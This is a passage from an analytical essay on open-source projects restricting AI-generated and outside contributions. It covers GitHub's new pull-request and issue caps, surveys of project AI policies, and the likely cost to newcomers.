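Ruiz also called tldraw's closure "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions". GitHub has since released several such tools. The codenote.pages.dev post, which also covers Jazzband's closure, still lists tldraw among the closed projects, so tldraw did not reopen immediately after the first of those tools was released.

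Ruiz also doubted that outside code is worth having now that AI has made writing it the easy part of the work. No tool can resolve that doubt, so it is a better argument for making the restrictions permanent than the one Seuros gives.

NetBSD's and QEMU's rules probably do not belong on the list. RedMonk describes NetBSD as following Gentoo, another operating system, which banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD treats AI-generated code as "tainted", meaning that its legal origin is in doubt. Language models may reproduce code they learned from, including code under the GPL, which has stricter conditions than NetBSD's own licence. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, seems to have had similar legal doubts.

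Neither rule is evidence that maintainers had too much to review. A clear court ruling on AI-generated code might give NetBSD reason to relax its rule, but a drop in bad submissions would give it little. So even if the rules last a long time, that would not support Seuros's explanation of why they do.

Seuros says only that Creative Commons' technology team thought the drawbacks of generative AI tools outweighed their benefits. Reviewing time may have been one of those drawbacks, but that would not mean the team received a flood of submissions.

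Nesbitt records an earlier case, from November 2025, in which the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines. Reading it once at 500 lines an hour would take 26 hours, so the case shows how much work one submission can create. But rejecting one change is not a general restriction on outside contributions, and many projects would also reject an unexpected change of that size from a human programmer.

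LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, is the one exception to the pattern in Nesbitt's timeline for January. It adopted a "human in the loop" rule, which accepts AI assistance as long as a person takes responsibility for the result.

### GitHub's new settings

GitHub released its first two settings for restricting pull requests in February. A project can turn pull requests off entirely, which also hides the existing ones, or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with permission to change its code. Under the second option, everyone can still read and comment on pull requests, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Projects can reverse either choice in the same menu. GitHub's *Disabling pull requests* explains that the old pull requests reappear if a project turns the feature back on.

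These settings exclude all strangers, including good contributors. On 17 June GitHub added a milder one, a cap on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a project at once. Anyone who reaches the cap has to wait until one of their pull requests is merged or closed before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards the limit of the person using it.

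In August, Choinière (2026) told fellow developers of the mapping software GRASS, in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, that projects can set the cap on open pull requests per user anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Choinière left the list of exemptions empty at first, so that the cap would also protect GRASS if somebody hijacked a regular contributor's account. That month GitHub also began letting organisations set one limit for all their projects. *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (GitHub, 2026) presents this as a way to save maintainers work.

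A cap limits how many pull requests a person can have open at once, so the number they can submit over time depends on how quickly maintainers close them. If the cap is two and maintainers take a week to close each request, one person can submit two a week. If maintainers close each one within an hour, the same person could submit 48 a day. Maintainers may therefore do better to leave bad requests open for a while.

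The cap also applies to each project separately. Seuros's "Security Advisor", who supposedly opened 2,400 pull requests in a week, could have sent two to each of 1,200 projects without exceeding a cap of two. GitHub acknowledges this gap in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* and says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

Since 29 June, GitHub has let projects limit the creation of new issues to collaborators. *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (GitHub, 2026) specifies that the setting covers issues created through Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Maintainers had wanted something like this since May 2025, when GitHub introduced AI-written issues and, according to RedMonk, in effect refused requests for a way to block them. The new setting can block AI-written issues from non-collaborators only by blocking all their other issues too. A less drastic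 option, a cap on open issues, was still in development when GitHub described its plans.

The latest change is the most relevant to whether closed projects can reopen. Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that maintainers have been able to exempt people from the cap automatically since 28 October. A person qualifies if their account is old enough or the project has merged enough of their pull requests, and the maintainers choose both thresholds. A project could, for example, allow a new contributor one open pull request and lift the cap after merging three.

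A record of merged work is a better test than the age of an account. Someone who sends AI-written changes to improve a CV may well have had a GitHub account for years, but three merged pull requests show that the person has done something useful for this project.

### How many projects have restrictions

Chiang also gives the broadest count of AI policies, from the tracking site Open Source Says No. On 20 November, the site listed 221 projects, of which 24 (about 11%) banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted them with conditions, such as disclosure or human review. The site listed 22 bans on 11 November, which is consistent with Chiang's figure if it added two more by 20 November.

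The list leaves out most small projects because it requires at least 5,000 stars, except for widely used infrastructure. It also measures something different from what Seuros describes, since a project can ban AI and still accept outside contributions. By contrast, tldraw rejects outside code but lets its own staff use AI.

Even the bans vary. The Immich photo manager project asks people not to open pull requests generated with a language model. The Meilisearch search engine project refuses AI-generated material in external contributions, which leaves its own developers free to use it. The maintainers of stb, a set of small C libraries, reject even bug reports that AI has only reviewed.

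According to ITmedia, the Linux Foundation's October survey found that 35% of projects had a formal policy permitting AI, while 32% had no policy and no plans for one. The remaining third would include any projects with bans and those still deciding. RedMonk found in February that most projects were undecided and that the big foundations' policies dealt mainly with licensing and offered maintainers little help with poor submissions.

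The outright closures that Seuros emphasises seem to be a minority response, and conditional acceptance is much more common. The Linux kernel is the most prominent example. In April, the project formalised rules that allow AI-assisted code if contributors disclose it and take responsibility for any bugs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Reddit’s r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers*.

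### Tighter rules, with more exceptions

Few of the rule changes since January have simply relaxed restrictions. Godot, whose maintainers had complained of exhaustion, now bans most AI-written code. GameMaker, another game engine, has adopted similar guidelines. They treat changes of up to 15 lines as trivial, leave larger ones to case-by-case judgement, and forbid AI agents from submitting pull requests, according to GamesRadar's *Game engine behind iconic indie games like Undertale enforces new AI guidelines*.

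The office suite LibreOffice tightened its AI policy on 24 November. Contributors now need approval from its engineering committee before they use a language model, and must be able to explain every changed line in their own words. They may not use AI to write bug reports or messages to other developers. According to IT之家's *开源办公套件 LibreOffice 新规*, the foundation behind LibreOffice says this is not a complete ban.

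These examples support Seuros's argument, but other restrictions have proved temporary. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, and in August it resumed accepting vulnerability reports after a month-long pause. Both changes concern reports rather than code, and curl has not restored its bounty. Still, Seuros treats curl as a leading example of permanent closure, although the project had partly reopened before Part 4 appeared.

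Some bans may also lose their force without being repealed. RedMonk predicted in February that AI-written code would become impossible to recognise, leaving bans largely symbolic. The experience of the ESLint project, which maintains a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, supports this. From 2022 the project paid outsiders for useful contributions. It decided not to pay for AI-generated work, so it asked people to disclose their use of AI and then tried to identify the work of those who didn't.

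Telling who had used AI became harder as the models improved. People began publicly accusing contributors of using it and privately warning Nicholas Zakas, ESLint's creator. In November ESLint ended its payments to contributors, which had come to $51,180 by the end of 2025. Zakas explains in ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) that the team was tired of trying to work out who had used AI, and that the cost was not the problem. ESLint still accepts AI-generated pull requests and says it is happy to have them.

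If projects cannot tell how somebody wrote a change, they have to judge either the change or the contributor. Vouch and GitHub's exemptions are both based on who the contributor is. I expect more projects to adopt such rules, since these keep working as AI-written code improves.

Seuros's prediction is therefore partly right. Part 4 also makes a weaker claim, that maintainers will stop assuming strangers mean well, and the newer rules fit it closely because strangers now have to earn trust they used to get automatically. The stronger claim, that there is no way back in, already looks wrong for Ghostty, but it is too early to say for tldraw.

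### What newcomers lose

A project that refuses outside contributions may lose future maintainers. ESLint's payments attracted repeat contributors, some of whom joined the team and are still there, although most had not known about the money when they sent their first change. *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that hosts many cloud-computing projects, calls open-source contributions one of the software industry's most powerful ways of learning. GitHub concedes that restrictions can do the most harm to first-time contributors acting in good faith.

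If that is right, a project could save reviewing time this year but have fewer reviewers in five years. That loss would take time to appear, so the evidence from 2026 cannot show how large it would be.

Chiang is more worried about the restriction on issues, because people who don't write code use issues to report problems. Chiang also warns against treating any of these restrictions as a security measure. The attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm published malicious code from accounts that projects already trusted, so keeping strangers out would not have stopped them. Chiang would rather let outsiders help review and test code, and get credit for it, which would add to review capacity instead of rationing it.

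Maintainers can reply that the open arrangement had already stopped working for newcomers. Craig McLuckie, co-founder of the software company Stacklok, told RedMonk that labelling a task "good first issue" used to attract ambitious young engineers, some of whom became regular contributors. He said the label now brings a flood of low-quality AI-written code within 24 hours. A sincere beginner in that queue has little chance of getting careful feedback. Some projects have forbidden AI on beginners' tasks, but like ESLint, they have difficulty telling who has used it.

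Limiting the pull request queue might therefore help beginners. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, said GitHub's cap had helped the team "want to review pull requests again". Homebrew's Mike McQuaid said the cap let the project keep accepting outside work at a level its maintainers could manage. GitHub published both comments to promote the feature, so they are probably among the most favourable it received.

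The harm to newcomers depends mainly on which restriction a project chooses. A cap of one or two open pull requests has almost no effect on first-time contributors, who need only one. Vouching is harder on people who know nobody in the project, and automatic closure leaves them no chance to contribute.

Maintainers can't always choose freely among these restrictions. A cap on pull requests per contributor will stop most of the bad ones if most come from a few prolific senders. But if a thousand strangers send one each, even the lowest cap lets them all through, and the project has to choose between reading them, requiring some form of introduction, and closing to outside contributions.
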